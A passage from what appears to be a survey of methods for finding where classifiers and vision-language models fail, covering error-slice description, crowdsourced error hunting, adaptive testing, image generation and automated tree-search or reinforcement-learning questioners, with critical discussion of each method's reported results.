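As in Han and colleagues' captions, a word gets a high weight if it is frequent in one text but uncommon in the others. The method also uses an image-and-text model to check whether the word fits the misclassified images better than the correctly classified ones.

The researchers planted three kinds of failure. In the first, a classifier for collapsed lungs learned to associate support devices with healthy patients. In the second, a classifier for enlarged hearts was trained on very few side-view X-rays of positive cases. In the third, they mislabeled 30% of the frontal X-rays that showed an abnormality. The table shows what share of the top ten examples in a discovered slice came from the planted slice.

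| Information used | Support devices | Side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| Image and metadata | 64% | 76% | 69% |
| Report and metadata | 55% | 85% | 74% |
| Metadata | 54% | 91% | 36% |
| All errors, without grouping | 47% | 30% | 67% |

Metadata worked so well for side views because it records the angle of the X-ray. A failure with no matching metadata field would be a harder test. The researchers also ran each search for up to five slices and reported the one that best matched the planted failure. A developer who didn't already know the failure could not choose a slice this way.

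The method found sensible words for the first two failures, including "tube", "line" and "lateral". For the wrongly labelled frontal X-rays it found "portable", because portable machines take X-rays from the front. The word was a useful clue but did not name the planted property, so a developer who took it literally might look for a fault in the portable machines.

### Revising a description until it fits

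*DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) uses two language models to describe the errors of text classifiers. It first divides the validation examples of each class into clusters, typically of 10–60 texts, and keeps the clusters where the classifier's error rate is above average. One language model, the explainer, writes a description of a cluster. The other, the evaluator, checks whether the description matches each text in the cluster and each text in a sample from other clusters.

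The description passes if it matches more than 80% of the texts in the cluster and fewer than 20% of the others. Otherwise, the explainer is shown which texts matched, writes down why the description failed and tries again, up to five times.

This loop tests whether a description identifies a cluster, not whether it separates errors from correct predictions. A description that fits every text in the cluster can pass even if the classifier gets half of them right, and it may not explain why the classifier gets the other half wrong.

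The revisions can also be slight. For a cluster of news stories about internet regulation, the first description said that science and technology articles discussed legal and regulatory challenges, and the revised one said that news articles debated such issues. Another revised description was about combating inflated prices during the Covid pandemic, while the three sample tweets from its cluster were about a central bank, the expenses of people on social assistance, and food rationing.

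To test whether the descriptions were useful, Menon and Srivastava had a language model generate 1,000 new training examples for the failing clusters. They gave the model sample texts from each cluster, alone or with either the first or the revised description. The table shows the accuracy of a small classifier, DistilBERT, before and after training on the new examples.

| Task | Before | Samples alone | First description | Revised description |
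|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question (TREC) | 58.5% | 78.0% | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| Topic of news story (AG News) | 75.8% | 80.7% | 81.0% | 83.4% |
| Sentiment of Covid tweets | 47.7% | 48.1% | 48.6% | 49.1% |

On question types, the new examples raised accuracy by 19.6 percentage points without any description, and the revised description added only 1.2 more. The revised description added 2.8 points on news stories and 1.0 on tweets. Only the news result was statistically significant on its own. Menon and Srivastava measured accuracy on the same validation set the errors came from, so the gains on fresh data may be smaller.

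Revision was less necessary when a stronger model, GPT-4, wrote the descriptions instead of GPT-3.5. Accuracy went from 81.1% with the first description to 79.6% with the revised one on question types, and from 86.4% to 86.9% on news stories. Training on generated examples lowered the accuracy of a larger classifier, RoBERTa, on the tweets from 55.1% to 47.6% when the examples were based on revised descriptions, and to 46.5% when they were based on samples alone.

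Menon and Srivastava also used the descriptions for active learning. The evaluator searched a pool of unlabelled texts for ones that matched the descriptions, and the researchers added these to the training data with their true labels. This worked better than choosing texts at random, especially on question types and tweets. Choosing the texts on which the classifier was least confident usually worked better still, although the gap narrowed as they added more examples.

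### Starting with tags

PRIME begins with the words. A tagging model lists what it recognises in each photograph, such as "grass", "walking" or "zoo", and PRIME discards the rare tags. For each class, it then tries every combination of up to four tags and reports a combination as a failure mode if it meets three conditions:

- It matches enough photographs, for example at least 30.
- The classifier's accuracy on those photographs is far below its accuracy on the whole class, for example by at least 30 percentage points.
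- Removing any tag raises accuracy by at least 10 points for a pair of tags, 5 for a set of three and 2.5 for a set of four.

The last condition keeps out irrelevant words. If accuracy is 42% on photographs tagged "black", "hang", "branch" and "leaf", and is still 42% when the "leaf" tag is not required, PRIME drops "leaf".

On the animal photographs, PRIME found 132 failure modes in under five minutes. However, 100 tags allow about 4.1 million combinations of up to four tags, so some of those that match enough photographs may show low accuracy by chance. Rezaei and colleagues therefore tested the 132 failure modes on new photographs. For about 86% of the failure modes, accuracy was again at least 25 points below normal.

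The count of 132 probably overstates the number of separate problems. For cats, a class that includes tigers, PRIME listed "zoo", "enclosure" and "habitat" as separate failure modes. These tags probably apply to many of the same photographs.

Rezaei and colleagues start with tags because they doubt that images in a cluster of nearby embeddings share much that words can describe. They measured the distances between CLIP embeddings of face photographs that people had labelled with 40 attributes. Pairs that shared at least five attributes were farther apart than a random pair 34% of the time, and pairs that shared at least seven were farther apart 25% of the time. If shared attributes had no effect, both figures would be 50%. So a cluster will often miss some photographs with the relevant attributes and include others without them.

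This is good evidence against assuming that every cluster has a simple description, but it does not rule out clustering. Distances fell as the number of shared attributes rose, and Domino uses the true and predicted labels as well as embeddings to form groups. A failure mode may also depend on one prominent property, such as a snowy background, that embeddings represent well even if they represent other attributes poorly.

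PRIME cannot find a failure mode if the tagging model has no tag for it or does not recognise it, and Rezaei and colleagues expect the method to work less well on specialised images such as X-rays. A tag also does not specify what it refers to, so "white" may describe a fox, the snow or a nearby sign.

### Testing hypotheses about objects and their relations

Tags are particularly poor at describing relations. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "hidden" fit both a bicycle partly hidden by a person and a person partly hidden by a bicycle. Zhang and colleagues' GH-ESD uses full phrases instead. They built it for object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object, and segmentation, in which it outlines each object's exact shape.

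Some of its hypotheses come from a language model that suggests what could make the task difficult, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. Others come from descriptions of regions in the images, which a language model turns into phrases. A vision-language model then looks at each object and answers whether the phrase fits. GH-ESD converts its raw scores for "yes" and "no" into a matching score between 0 and 1:

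c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If the hypothesis is right, errors should become more common as c rises. GH-ESD takes the objects with c above 0.5, sorts them by c, divides them into overlapping windows and fits a line to the errors in each window. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest upward slope exceeds 0.2. In one test, it accepted the hypothesis that large rubbish containers resembling trucks cause errors. It rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend, and could not confirm "cars occluded severely by trees" because it had too few examples.

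Choosing the steepest of many slopes could select chance patterns, especially since a window can contain as few as five objects. But Zhang and colleagues got nearly the same results with a rank-correlation test that requires statistical significance. On a score that combines precision and recall, that test got 0.78 and the slopes got 0.77.

For the main test, three researchers studied the errors of four object detectors and wrote 21 descriptions of failures. GH-ESD produced 102 hypotheses, few enough for a developer to read in an afternoon. A language model classified 74% of them as related to one of the researchers' descriptions, and 90% of the descriptions as covered. HiBug2, which searches combinations of tags, produced 3,666 slices. Of these, 36% were relevant, and together they covered 71% of the descriptions.

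The researchers had replaced all other predictions in the test data with correct answers, so the benchmark tests whether a method can find failures that experts had already recognised and described. This may favour hypotheses drawn from a language model's general knowledge. With these hypotheses alone, an average of 62% of the top ten examples were correct, compared with 21% for hypotheses drawn from the images and 73% for both together. The image-based hypotheses may be more useful when a failure is specific to one dataset.

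### Grouping errors by mispredicted concepts

All these methods use another model to supply or match the words, and that model may describe an image in terms that did not affect the classifier's decision. Konforti and colleagues address this with CB-SLICE, which works on a concept bottleneck model. This kind of classifier first predicts a set of named concepts, then chooses the label using only those predictions. A bird classifier might predict "black bill", "medium size" and "lake", then label the image "water bird".

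CB-SLICE looks at the validation images that the model misclassifies. To find the concepts that matter most to the errors, it changes one concept at a time and measures the effect on the predicted label:

T = (1 − c) × D(prediction with the concept absent, original prediction) + c × D(prediction with the concept present, original prediction)

Here c is the model's probability that the concept is present, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. CB-SLICE averages T over the errors in each class and keeps the ten concepts with the highest averages.

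CB-SLICE then groups the misclassified images with a mixture model, using the model's raw scores for those concepts. Two extra terms favor groups whose images share their true concepts and their predicted concepts. Finally, CB-SLICE describes each group with keywords, which are the concepts that would most change which images belong to it. Each keyword shows whether the model predicted the concept as present or absent, and whether that prediction was right.

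Describing failures in words can separate two kinds that need different fixes. In one test, a model added two handwritten digits. In one group of errors, it misread the right-hand 3 as a 2, so it needed to recognise 3s better. In another group, it read both digits correctly as 1s but still got the sum wrong, because it had trained on very few pairs of 1s that were not red. More examples of such pairs would be the obvious remedy.

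Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with other methods on four datasets with known failures. The table gives the share of images that belonged to the known slice, first among the top ten images and then in the whole discovered slice.

| Dataset | Top ten: CB-SLICE | Top ten: best rival | Whole slice: CB-SLICE | Whole slice: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on unusual backgrounds) | 83% | 62% (Domino) | 76% | 25% (HiBug2) |
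| CelebA (blond men, women with heavy make-up) | 84% | 64% (Domino) | 66% | 53% (Domino) |
| MetaShift (outdoor cats, indoor dogs) | 91% | 86% (Domino) | 86% | 72% (GEORGE) |
| MNIST-Sum (adding digits) | 100% | 50% (HiBug2) | 95% | 56% (HiBug2) |

The comparison favours CB-SLICE in some ways. CB-SLICE used concept labels, which Domino did not, and these included the backgrounds and other properties behind the known failures. On Waterbirds it also formed ten slices to Domino's four, which gave it more chances at a good match, and the score counts only the best match for each known slice. Zhang and colleagues report 100% in the top ten for Domino on Waterbirds, so the results depend on the set-up. Konforti and colleagues made the task harder by keeping the known failures rare, with only 44 water birds on land among 3,696 validation images.

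They also argue that other methods name the wrong attribute. For one group of women whom the classifier labelled as men, Bias-to-Text gave the explanation "native", which is irrelevant, and Domino gave "man", which only repeats the classifier's mistake.

Konforti and colleagues' argument about the birds is less convincing. For a group of land birds labelled as water birds, the other methods gave words such as "beach" and "ocean", while CB-SLICE found that the model had wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds, so this mistake pushes the model towards the wrong label. Konforti and colleagues argue that the background alone cannot explain the errors, because the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly.

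But the same model misclassified 19.4% of land birds on water backgrounds and only 0.3% on land backgrounds. The background evidently has a large effect, and it may cause the model to predict the wrong size for the bird. In that case, "ocean" is an incomplete explanation rather than a wrong one. Putting the same birds on land and checking whether the model still predicts "medium size" would help settle this.

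CB-SLICE requires a concept bottleneck model and labels for its concepts. The Waterbirds model used 116 concepts. If the labels leave out the property behind a failure, CB-SLICE cannot name that property. Konforti and colleagues note that developers can build a bottleneck on top of an existing network and that the gap in accuracy with ordinary networks is narrowing. In their own tests, however, the gap on the difficult groups was large. An ordinary network correctly classified 76% of indoor dogs and 96% of blond men, while the bottleneck model correctly classified 42% and 70%. A developer who trains a bottleneck model to debug an ordinary classifier may therefore find failures that the ordinary classifier does not have.

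## Looking for failures outside the dataset

Every method described so far works on inputs that someone has already collected. To learn how the classifier handles white dogs when the collection contains none, someone has to find or make a picture of one and run the classifier on it.

A searcher could try an unlimited number of inputs, and most will not cause an error, so the searcher needs a way to decide where to look. New inputs also come without labels, so when the searcher and the classifier disagree, the searcher may be wrong.

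### Paying people to beat the classifier

Attenberg and colleagues described Beat the Machine in 2011 and again in a 2015 journal paper. They recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, to search the web for pages that a classifier would misclassify. A worker earned one cent for every five URLs submitted and up to 50 cents for each page that beat the classifier. A separate group of trusted people supplied the true labels.

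The first design did not work well because workers waited between a few minutes and a few hours to learn whether a page had counted, so they could not tell whether they were playing well. The researchers then showed them the classifier's label immediately and credited a provisional bonus, which became permanent after a person checked the page.

In this version, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the hate speech filter had flagged, because these are much easier to find than hateful pages that it passes. Some also submitted random addresses and claimed that the classifier was wrong about them. The researchers therefore split the task in two. In the half that asked for hateful pages the filter had passed, the system could immediately reject any page that the filter had clearly flagged.

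Finally, they tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. Workers earned the full 50 cents for an error made at nearly 100% confidence, and proportionally less for one made at 75%. They also got a small bonus if the classifier was right but had low confidence, for example if it gave a hateful page only a 60% chance of being hateful.

Attenberg and colleagues ran this design against two classifiers and compared it with a random sample that contained equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence. For hate speech, 27% of the workers' pages were errors, compared with 9% of the sample. For adult content, just over 25% of the workers' pages were errors, compared with 16% of the sample. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had classified the page as harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most of the errors in the random sample were near misses. Drawing more of the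 sample from low-confidence pages would have raised its error rate, but only by adding errors on pages already known to be uncertain.

These percentages measure errors per page labelled. They leave out search time, and a worker may have looked at many pages before submitting one. They also count errors rather than failure modes. The bonus rose with confidence but not novelty, so a worker who found one kind of page that fooled the filter had an incentive to submit more like it.

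The researchers checked that the errors followed patterns. They trained a new classifier to separate the hateful pages from the harmless ones among the errors the workers had found. It did well on errors left out of its training, which would be unlikely if each error were isolated. It did poorly on the errors from the random sample, and a classifier trained on those did poorly on the errors the workers had found, so the two methods were finding different kinds of errors. But Attenberg and colleagues did not group the pages the workers had found or describe what they had in common.

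### Contradicting the classifier's rules

In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) give workers more direction. They first train a decision tree to predict which inputs the classifier will assign to the critical class with high confidence. Each branch of the tree is a short rule. For a classifier of film reviews, one rule might be that the classifier will confidently label a review positive if it contains "best" but not "bad".

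A worker then sees a review that fits the rule. If the review is really negative, the worker reports it as an error. If it is positive, the worker tries to rewrite it to make it negative while still fitting the rule, for example "The best part was leaving early." A worker who cannot do this rejects the task. Each of these actions subtracts a fixed amount from the score, and each confident error adds 1.

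A bandit algorithm chooses the next rule by Thompson sampling. It keeps a range of plausible rewards for each rule, draws a random value from each range and picks the rule with the highest draw. Rules with few results have wide ranges, so the algorithm still picks them occasionally.

Vandenhof and Law compared the method with the bandit search of Lakkaraju and colleagues, which can only choose from existing inputs. The method's total utility was 67.5% higher on film reviews, 32.1% higher on food reviews and 68.5% higher on text messages. Errors already in the pool and errors that workers wrote both made up a substantial share of the total. Choosing rules at random worked about as well as choosing them with the bandit. Using rules made a large difference on two of the datasets, but not on film reviews, where the rules described the classifier poorly, with a precision of only 60.7%.

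The classifier in these tests was a logistic regression on word counts, and the researchers had removed part of its training data to create confident errors. A word-count classifier ignores word order, so anyone who knows which words matter can fool it easily. A few short rules would probably describe a modern neural network much less well, and so would help workers less.

### Reports from users

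People who use a deployed classifier come across inputs that its developers never thought to collect. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, propose asking them for short written accounts of how or why a system failed. For a classifier, asking why is usually more useful, because the wrong label already shows how it failed. A traveller at a passport booth might write that the camera missed a pair of glasses because the frames were transparent.

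To try this out, the researchers trained a glasses detector that was more than 99% accurate. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to explain three of its errors, and collected 163 reports. A program called Deblinder extracts key phrases from the reports and places those with similar meanings near each other on a map. A developer who sees "thin", "transparent" and "rims" close together can hypothesize that the detector misses glasses with thin or clear frames.

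Many reports of errors on people with clear frames would not establish a failure mode, because the detector may still be right about most such people. The frames may also not be the cause. Cabrera and colleagues point out that the people in the reports might all have been wearing their glasses low on the face. Deblinder therefore lets the developer search the photo site Flickr for more pictures that fit the hypothesis. The developer can also edit a picture, for example by darkening the frames, and see whether the prediction changes.

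All ten practitioners in one study found consistent failures they could back with evidence. But the experiment did not test whether reports reveal failures outside the dataset, because the researchers had picked out the errors from labelled photographs and the workers only explained them. In real use, people also have to notice an error and know where to report it. *FLARE-AI*, which surveys 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI, says that even researchers often do not know what to report or to whom, and that the organisations that receive reports rarely share them.

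### Adaptive testing of text classifiers

People can quickly judge whether a sentence is a fair test of a classifier, but they are slow to think up new tests. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) present AdaTest, a program that uses GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to write tests for a person to judge.

A test consists of an input and an expectation about the classifier's output. For example, a sentiment classifier should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative. The user starts with a few tests on one topic, which the classifier may well pass. AdaTest puts about seven of them in a prompt for a language model, with the ones closest to failure near the end, where they influence the language model most. The language model writes 25 to 150 similar tests. AdaTest runs them all through the classifier, ranks them by how badly the classifier does,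 and shows the user the top few. The user keeps the valid ones, which go into later prompts, and can group them into subtopics.

Repeating this moves the search towards inputs that the classifier gets wrong. One user began with "This is not good", which a commercial sentiment classifier gave a probability of 0 of being positive. Later suggestions included "I didn't think the pizza was any good", at 0.28, and "I didn't think the eggs were very good", at 0.94. The last is a confident error, and the steps leading to it show that the classifier mishandles this form of negation.

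Ribeiro and Lundberg asked ten people with a background in machine learning to look for failures on given topics for eight minutes per task. The participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, a tool that fills in sentence templates written by the user. Earlier CheckList tests on some of the same topics had found error rates of only 0–4% in the same classifier. Templates can miss a failure that depends on small details. For example, the classifier correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but labelled "I really like this place" as neutral.

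Another 24 people, none with a technical background, tested Perspective, a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. They looked for acceptable political statements that it would flag as toxic, and found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as when they typed in their own. All of them worked without AdaTest first, so practice may explain part of the gain. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice improved the rate by a factor of 2.5 at most.

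Half of these testers were progressive and half were conservative, and each wrote statements for both sides. Other people judged whether they could see themselves posting the statements written for their own side. They said yes to about twice as many when the tester shared their politics. A failure found by an outsider may therefore be a statement that the supposedly affected group would not make.

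Both studies supplied the topics and counted failures within them, so they show how fast AdaTest can gather examples of a suspected problem but are weaker evidence of whether it can find problems nobody suspects. A more relevant case study involved a software company developing a classifier to detect tasks in emails and meeting notes. Its team had already searched for failures with CheckList and generated training data with GPT-3. In an hour with AdaTest, two team members found many more failures, including several kinds they had not thought to test, such as tasks that follow a clause beginning with "while".

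Topics found while testing one classifier are also a useful starting point for testing another. Ribeiro and Lundberg took tests developed on Microsoft's sentiment classifier and ran them on Google's. Most topics exposed failures immediately. The immigration topic exposed none at first, but one round of new suggestions found some.

After retraining the classifier on the failures, the user has to search for failures again, because the first repair often overcorrects. A sentiment classifier retrained on neutral statements about immigration began to label "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. In another test, retraining a duplicate-question classifier on template sentences lowered its accuracy on a difficult outside dataset from 44.4% to 32.9%, while retraining it over several rounds of AdaTest raised its accuracy to 53.8%.

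Ribeiro and Lundberg ended these rounds when failures became hard to find. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) tested another method on their data and topics and reported that it revealed more bugs than AdaTest. Failures can evidently remain after a search stops finding them. A later version of AdaTest, described in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), shows suggestions for new topics in a separate part of the screen and lets users answer "Not sure" when they cannot decide whether the classifier's output is right.

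### One round of AdaVision

In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to images. Their program, AdaVision, retrieves images rather than generating them. It searches LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion images and accompanying texts from the web.

Suppose a developer wants to know when an image classifier fails on bananas. The search then goes as follows:

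1. The developer types "a photo of a banana". AdaVision computes the CLIP embedding of these words and retrieves the images with the nearest embeddings.
2. The classifier labels the images, and the developer marks a few of the results as passed, failed or off-topic, looking for failures first. An image is off-topic if it contains no banana or is unlike anything the classifier would meet in use.
3. AdaVision picks up to three of the on-topic images, preferably failures, and mixes their embeddings in random proportions. It combines the result with the embedding of the words to make a new query, and retrieves more images.
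4. Two small classifiers, trained on the developer's marks, sort the new images so that likely failures come first and likely off-topic images last. They take less than a second to train, so AdaVision retrains them after every round.
5. The developer marks a few more images and may now see a pattern. If many of the failures show bananas on kitchen counters, which the classifier labels as microwaves, the developer can rename the topic "banana on a kitchen countertop" and continue from there.
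6. Once the developer has explored the topic, GPT-3 suggests others. AdaVision asks it, for instance, for unusual varieties of banana or conditions that would make one hard to see, and includes earlier topics with high failure rates as examples. The developer chooses which to pursue.

The new query in step 3 is

q = [sin((1 − λ)α) / sin α] · q_i + [sin(λα) / sin α] · q_t

Here q_i is the mixture of image embeddings, q_t is the embedding of the words, α is the angle between them and λ is a random number from 0 to 1. As λ increases from 0 to 1, the query moves along the arc from q_i to q_t. A small λ therefore keeps the query close to the known failures, and a larger one moves it back toward the topic as a whole.

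The starting topic can come from any source, including a description produced by a method such as PRIME or DISCERN. The developer's marks supply the true labels and guide the search.

### What AdaVision found

Gao and colleagues recruited 40 people who had taken at least a graduate course in a relevant field. Some tested ViT-H/14, one of the best image classifiers of the time, and the rest tested an object detector or a program that writes image captions. Each person used AdaVision for 15–20 minutes and a simpler version, which searched only by topic name, for the same time. Participants found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with the simpler version. Twelve of the 40 found two or more failure modes with AdaVision, compared with one person using the simpler version. Most people still found at most one failure mode per AdaVision session, so covering a classifier with many classes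 would take a lot of human time.

The researchers then compared AdaVision with Domino, which groups errors in a test set automatically. Each method produced five topics for each of six classes, including bananas, brooms and candles. For every topic, the researchers retrieved new images matching its description and checked the first 50. The table shows how often two classifiers failed on these images.

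| Source of the images | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| General description ("a photo of a banana") | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet test images | 11.5% | 23.7% |
| Domino, captions from templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, captions from a captioning model | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Failure rates on AdaVision's topics were two to four times those on Domino's. The researchers had already excluded 62% of Domino's template captions and 33% of its other captions from the comparison because they were nonsensical or did not mention the right object. Domino's captions often missed the cause of the errors. One described a woman sitting on a chair and holding a broom, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images that matched it.

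The figures for ResNet-50 are particularly strong evidence, because people had found AdaVision's topics by testing ViT-H/14, whereas Domino had analysed ResNet-50's own errors. But AdaVision had some advantages. A person spent about 20 minutes on each class, and the researchers took the five topics with the most failures from each session. AdaVision also searched for topics in the same image collection that supplied the new test images, although the researchers excluded any image a user had already seen. Domino had only the classifier's errors on ImageNet, and a highly accurate classifier makes few errors.

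Retraining ViT-H/14 on 600 images from AdaVision's topics raised its accuracy on other images of the same kinds from 72.6% to 91.2%. More than half of the gain came from training on this sort of web image, since 600 ordinary images of the same classes raised accuracy to 82.5%. Accuracy also rose on pictures from Google Image Search, from 76.7% to 90.6%, and overall accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same. Gao and colleagues also checked whether the classifier had overcorrected. For example, after training it to recognise bananas on kitchen counters, they tested it on microwaves in kitchens. Accuracy on such contrasting topics did not fall.

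AdaVision can retrieve only images that are in its collection and that CLIP can match to words. Gao and colleagues expect it to work less well on medical and satellite images, and on descriptions that involve several relations between objects.

### Generating the images

If no suitable image exists, a program can make one. *Defuse* (Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi, 2021) does this with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. One compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and the other turns a latent code back into an image. A small change to the code produces a slightly different but usually realistic image, such as a 6 with a thinner loop.

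Defuse adds random noise to the latent code of each training image several times and keeps the resulting images that the classifier labels differently from the original. It then groups their codes with a mixture model, with the number of groups inferred from the data. Each group is a region of the latent space where errors are common, so Defuse can draw any number of similar images from it. A person looks at a sample, decides whether it shows a real failure and gives the whole group one label. In one case, Defuse found 50 km/h speed limit signs that a classifier had classified as 80 km/h.

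Retraining adds the loss on these labelled images, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the loss on the original training data. The table shows accuracy on the generated images and on the ordinary test set.

| Classifier | Groups labelled | Generated images, before / after | Test set, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19 | 29.1% / 96.4% | 98.3% / 99.1% |
| House numbers | 6 | 31.2% / 99.9% | 93.2% / 92.8% |
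| Traffic signs | 8 | 27.8% / 85.6% | 98.7% / 97.7% |

This takes very little human effort because each group needs only one label. But the large improvements are on generated images, and they don't show how the classifiers would do on real images with the same peculiarities. On traffic signs, the error rate on real test images rose from 1.3% to 2.3%, although Slack and colleagues describe the repair as maintaining performance on the test set.

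The autoencoder also has to learn what images look like from a dataset. If it learns from the classifier's training set, it can generate odd versions of what that set contains, but it is unlikely to generate a white dog if all the dogs in the set are black.

A text-to-image model trained on pictures from the web doesn't have this difficulty with white dogs. Most text-to-image models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image that fits the text remains. Gao and colleagues describe a method by Wiles and colleagues that groups a classifier's errors, writes a caption for each group and generates new images from the captions. They say that failure rates on AdaVision's topics were orders of magnitude higher. Because the captions in the Wiles method come from errors in an existing dataset, it mainly tests whether a known group of errors extends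 to new images.

The text prompt for a generated image serves as its true label, but the image may not match the prompt. Retrieved photographs mostly avoid this problem. Suppose a developer generates 1,000 images of white dogs, and 50 of them look like something else. If the classifier correctly labels those 50 as something else, they all count as failures. If it also mislabels 1% of the other 950, that adds only nine or ten failures, so more than 80% of the apparent failures would be the image generator's mistakes. If it mislabeled 30% of the other 950, the share would be only about 15%. The problem is therefore worst for accurate classifiers, whose remaining failures are the hardest to find.

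A search that moves towards failures makes this problem worse, because it also moves towards prompts that the generator handles badly, which produce many apparent failures. Defuse has the same problem, since noise can turn a 6 into what most people would read as a 1. Its human check should catch this if the images in a group all look alike, but if a group contains both 6s and 1s, no single label is right for all of them.

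### Searching without a person

Since 2025, researchers have automated the whole search for language models and vision-language models. *ProbeLLM* uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Each node of the tree holds a question the model has already been asked, a checked answer, and whether the model got it wrong. The program works down the tree using the same kind of rule as Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit search, favouring branches that have exposed many failures and those it has hardly tried. Unlike in the bandit search, each choice leads to a new question instead of one from a fixed pool.

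The program divides its search between two trees. One looks for new areas of weakness. It sorts the earlier questions into clusters, takes a typical question from each and asks a language model to write one on a different topic. The other makes small changes to a promising question, such as substituting a different name or quantity. The language model can run code and search the web to check the right answer, so it does not have to rely on its own knowledge.

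*ProbeLLM* also proposes a score for searches, in which each failure mode earns one point per failure, up to a cap. With a cap of 5, twenty failures of one kind score 5, while five failures of each of four kinds score 20. The search is guided by failure counts and relies on the first tree for variety; it does not maximise this score directly.

To group the failures, the program embeds each question together with a description of what went wrong with the answer. This keeps questions from being grouped merely because they share a subject. A language model then describes each group from a few typical failures and some at its edges, each paired with a similar question that the model being tested answered correctly. These correctly answered questions help keep the description from being too broad.

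Across 12 language models and five benchmarks, with 100 questions per benchmark, 31–90% of the questions exposed an error. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, the range was 71–90%, compared with 38–67% for an earlier automated method. The failures on this model formed 19 groups, while its failures on the original benchmark questions formed four. The new groups had about 13 failures each instead of 60, so some of the increase may come from dividing failures more finely. For the five models with published figures, 32–51% of failures belonged to no group.

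Human reviewers judged about 94% of the generated questions to be answerable. If the other 6% all counted as failures, they would make up nearly a fifth of the failures of a model with a 36% error rate, about the lowest on several of the benchmarks. As with generated images, bad test cases make up a larger share of the failures when the model makes fewer errors.

### A questioner that learns from failures

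Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, train the searcher itself. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. One vision-language model, the questioner, looks at a photograph and writes questions about it. The model under test answers them, and a stronger model judges whether each question was valid and each answer correct. The reward for a question is

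a · (d_meaning + d_wording) · V · (1 − C) − b · (1 − V)

V is 1 if the question is valid, and C is 1 if the answer is correct. The questioner is rewarded only for a valid question that gets a wrong answer, and is penalized by b for an invalid question. The constant a sets the size of the reward. d_meaning is 1 minus the question's similarity to the closest earlier failure on the same photograph. d_wording is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of times the question's first two words have occurred in earlier failures, so "How many" scores 1 the first time and 0.1 after nine uses.

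The researchers tested a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 1,000 photographs. It answered 47.6% of the trained questioner's valid questions wrongly, compared with 39.9% for the best method without reinforcement learning. The trained questioner's questions tested 126 distinct skills, such as damage detection and pattern matching, compared with 109 for the untrained questioner, the highest count among the other methods. These are counts of the skills the questions called for, not of failure modes. A questioner that was first trained on existing collections of hard questions raised the error rate to 50.7% but tested only 109 skills.

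The next table shows what happened when the researchers removed the rewards for variety.

| Reward for variety | Valid questions | Wrong answers | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 67% | 108 |
| Meaning only | 87% | 57% | 118 |
| Meaning and wording | 83% | 48% | 126 |

Without these rewards, the questioner found the most errors by asking nearly the same question repeatedly. The bonus in Beat the Machine gave workers a similar incentive to repeat themselves. A high failure rate may therefore mean that a search keeps finding the same weakness.

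The published percentages are also less certain than they appear, because a separate AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, decided which questions were valid and which answers were wrong. People agreed with it about validity 80% of the time and about the answers 75% of the time.

Stronger models failed less often. With the same small questioner, the newer and larger Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 29% of valid questions. A larger questioner raised its error rate to 39%. Some weaknesses, including difficulty reading signs, logos and labels, persisted in all three models tested.

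### What carries over to classifiers

These automated searches test models that can answer any question, so a model can be tested with many questions about one photograph, such as the colour of a dog's collar or the number of legs in view. A cat and dog classifier only labels the animal as a cat or a dog, so the search has to change the image to find a new failure. The questioner uses only its 1,000 photographs. A search for failures on new images needs either a large collection to search or a generator that reliably draws what the prompt describes.

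Text classifiers are a better fit, because a language model can write new inputs directly. A tree search could vary a comment that a moderation filter misclassifies, or write one on a subject not yet tried. However, the true label of a new comment can be hard to establish. *ProbeLLM* uses only questions with definite answers, which a program can often check by running code or looking up a fact. Neither method can determine whether a political comment is toxic, and in Ribeiro and Lundberg's study even people's judgements of such comments depended on whose views the comments were meant to express. An automated search of a moderation filter would still need people to check its results, preferably including some from the groups the filter affects.

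The rewards for variety need no such adjustment, since they depend only on how similar a new failure is to earlier ones. Describing a group of failures alongside similar successes should also work for classifiers. Neither automated search takes the model's confidence into account, so a developer who wants to find confident errors would need to add it to the reward. They could multiply the reward for each error by the classifier's confidence, much as Attenberg and colleagues scaled their workers' bonuses.

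## Relabelling and hypothesis-driven search compared

Lippmann and colleagues compared relabelling with a hypothesis-driven method in an experiment that gave each the same number of new training examples. Chang and colleagues used a mathematical model to compare how long each method would take to fix every failure.

### Explaining one error and proposing another

Lippmann and colleagues used three tasks with two labels each. The tasks are to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), whether a film review is positive or negative (IMDB), and whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI). For each task they trained two classifiers, one built on BERT, a small language model from 2018, and one on Llama 2, which is about 60 times larger.

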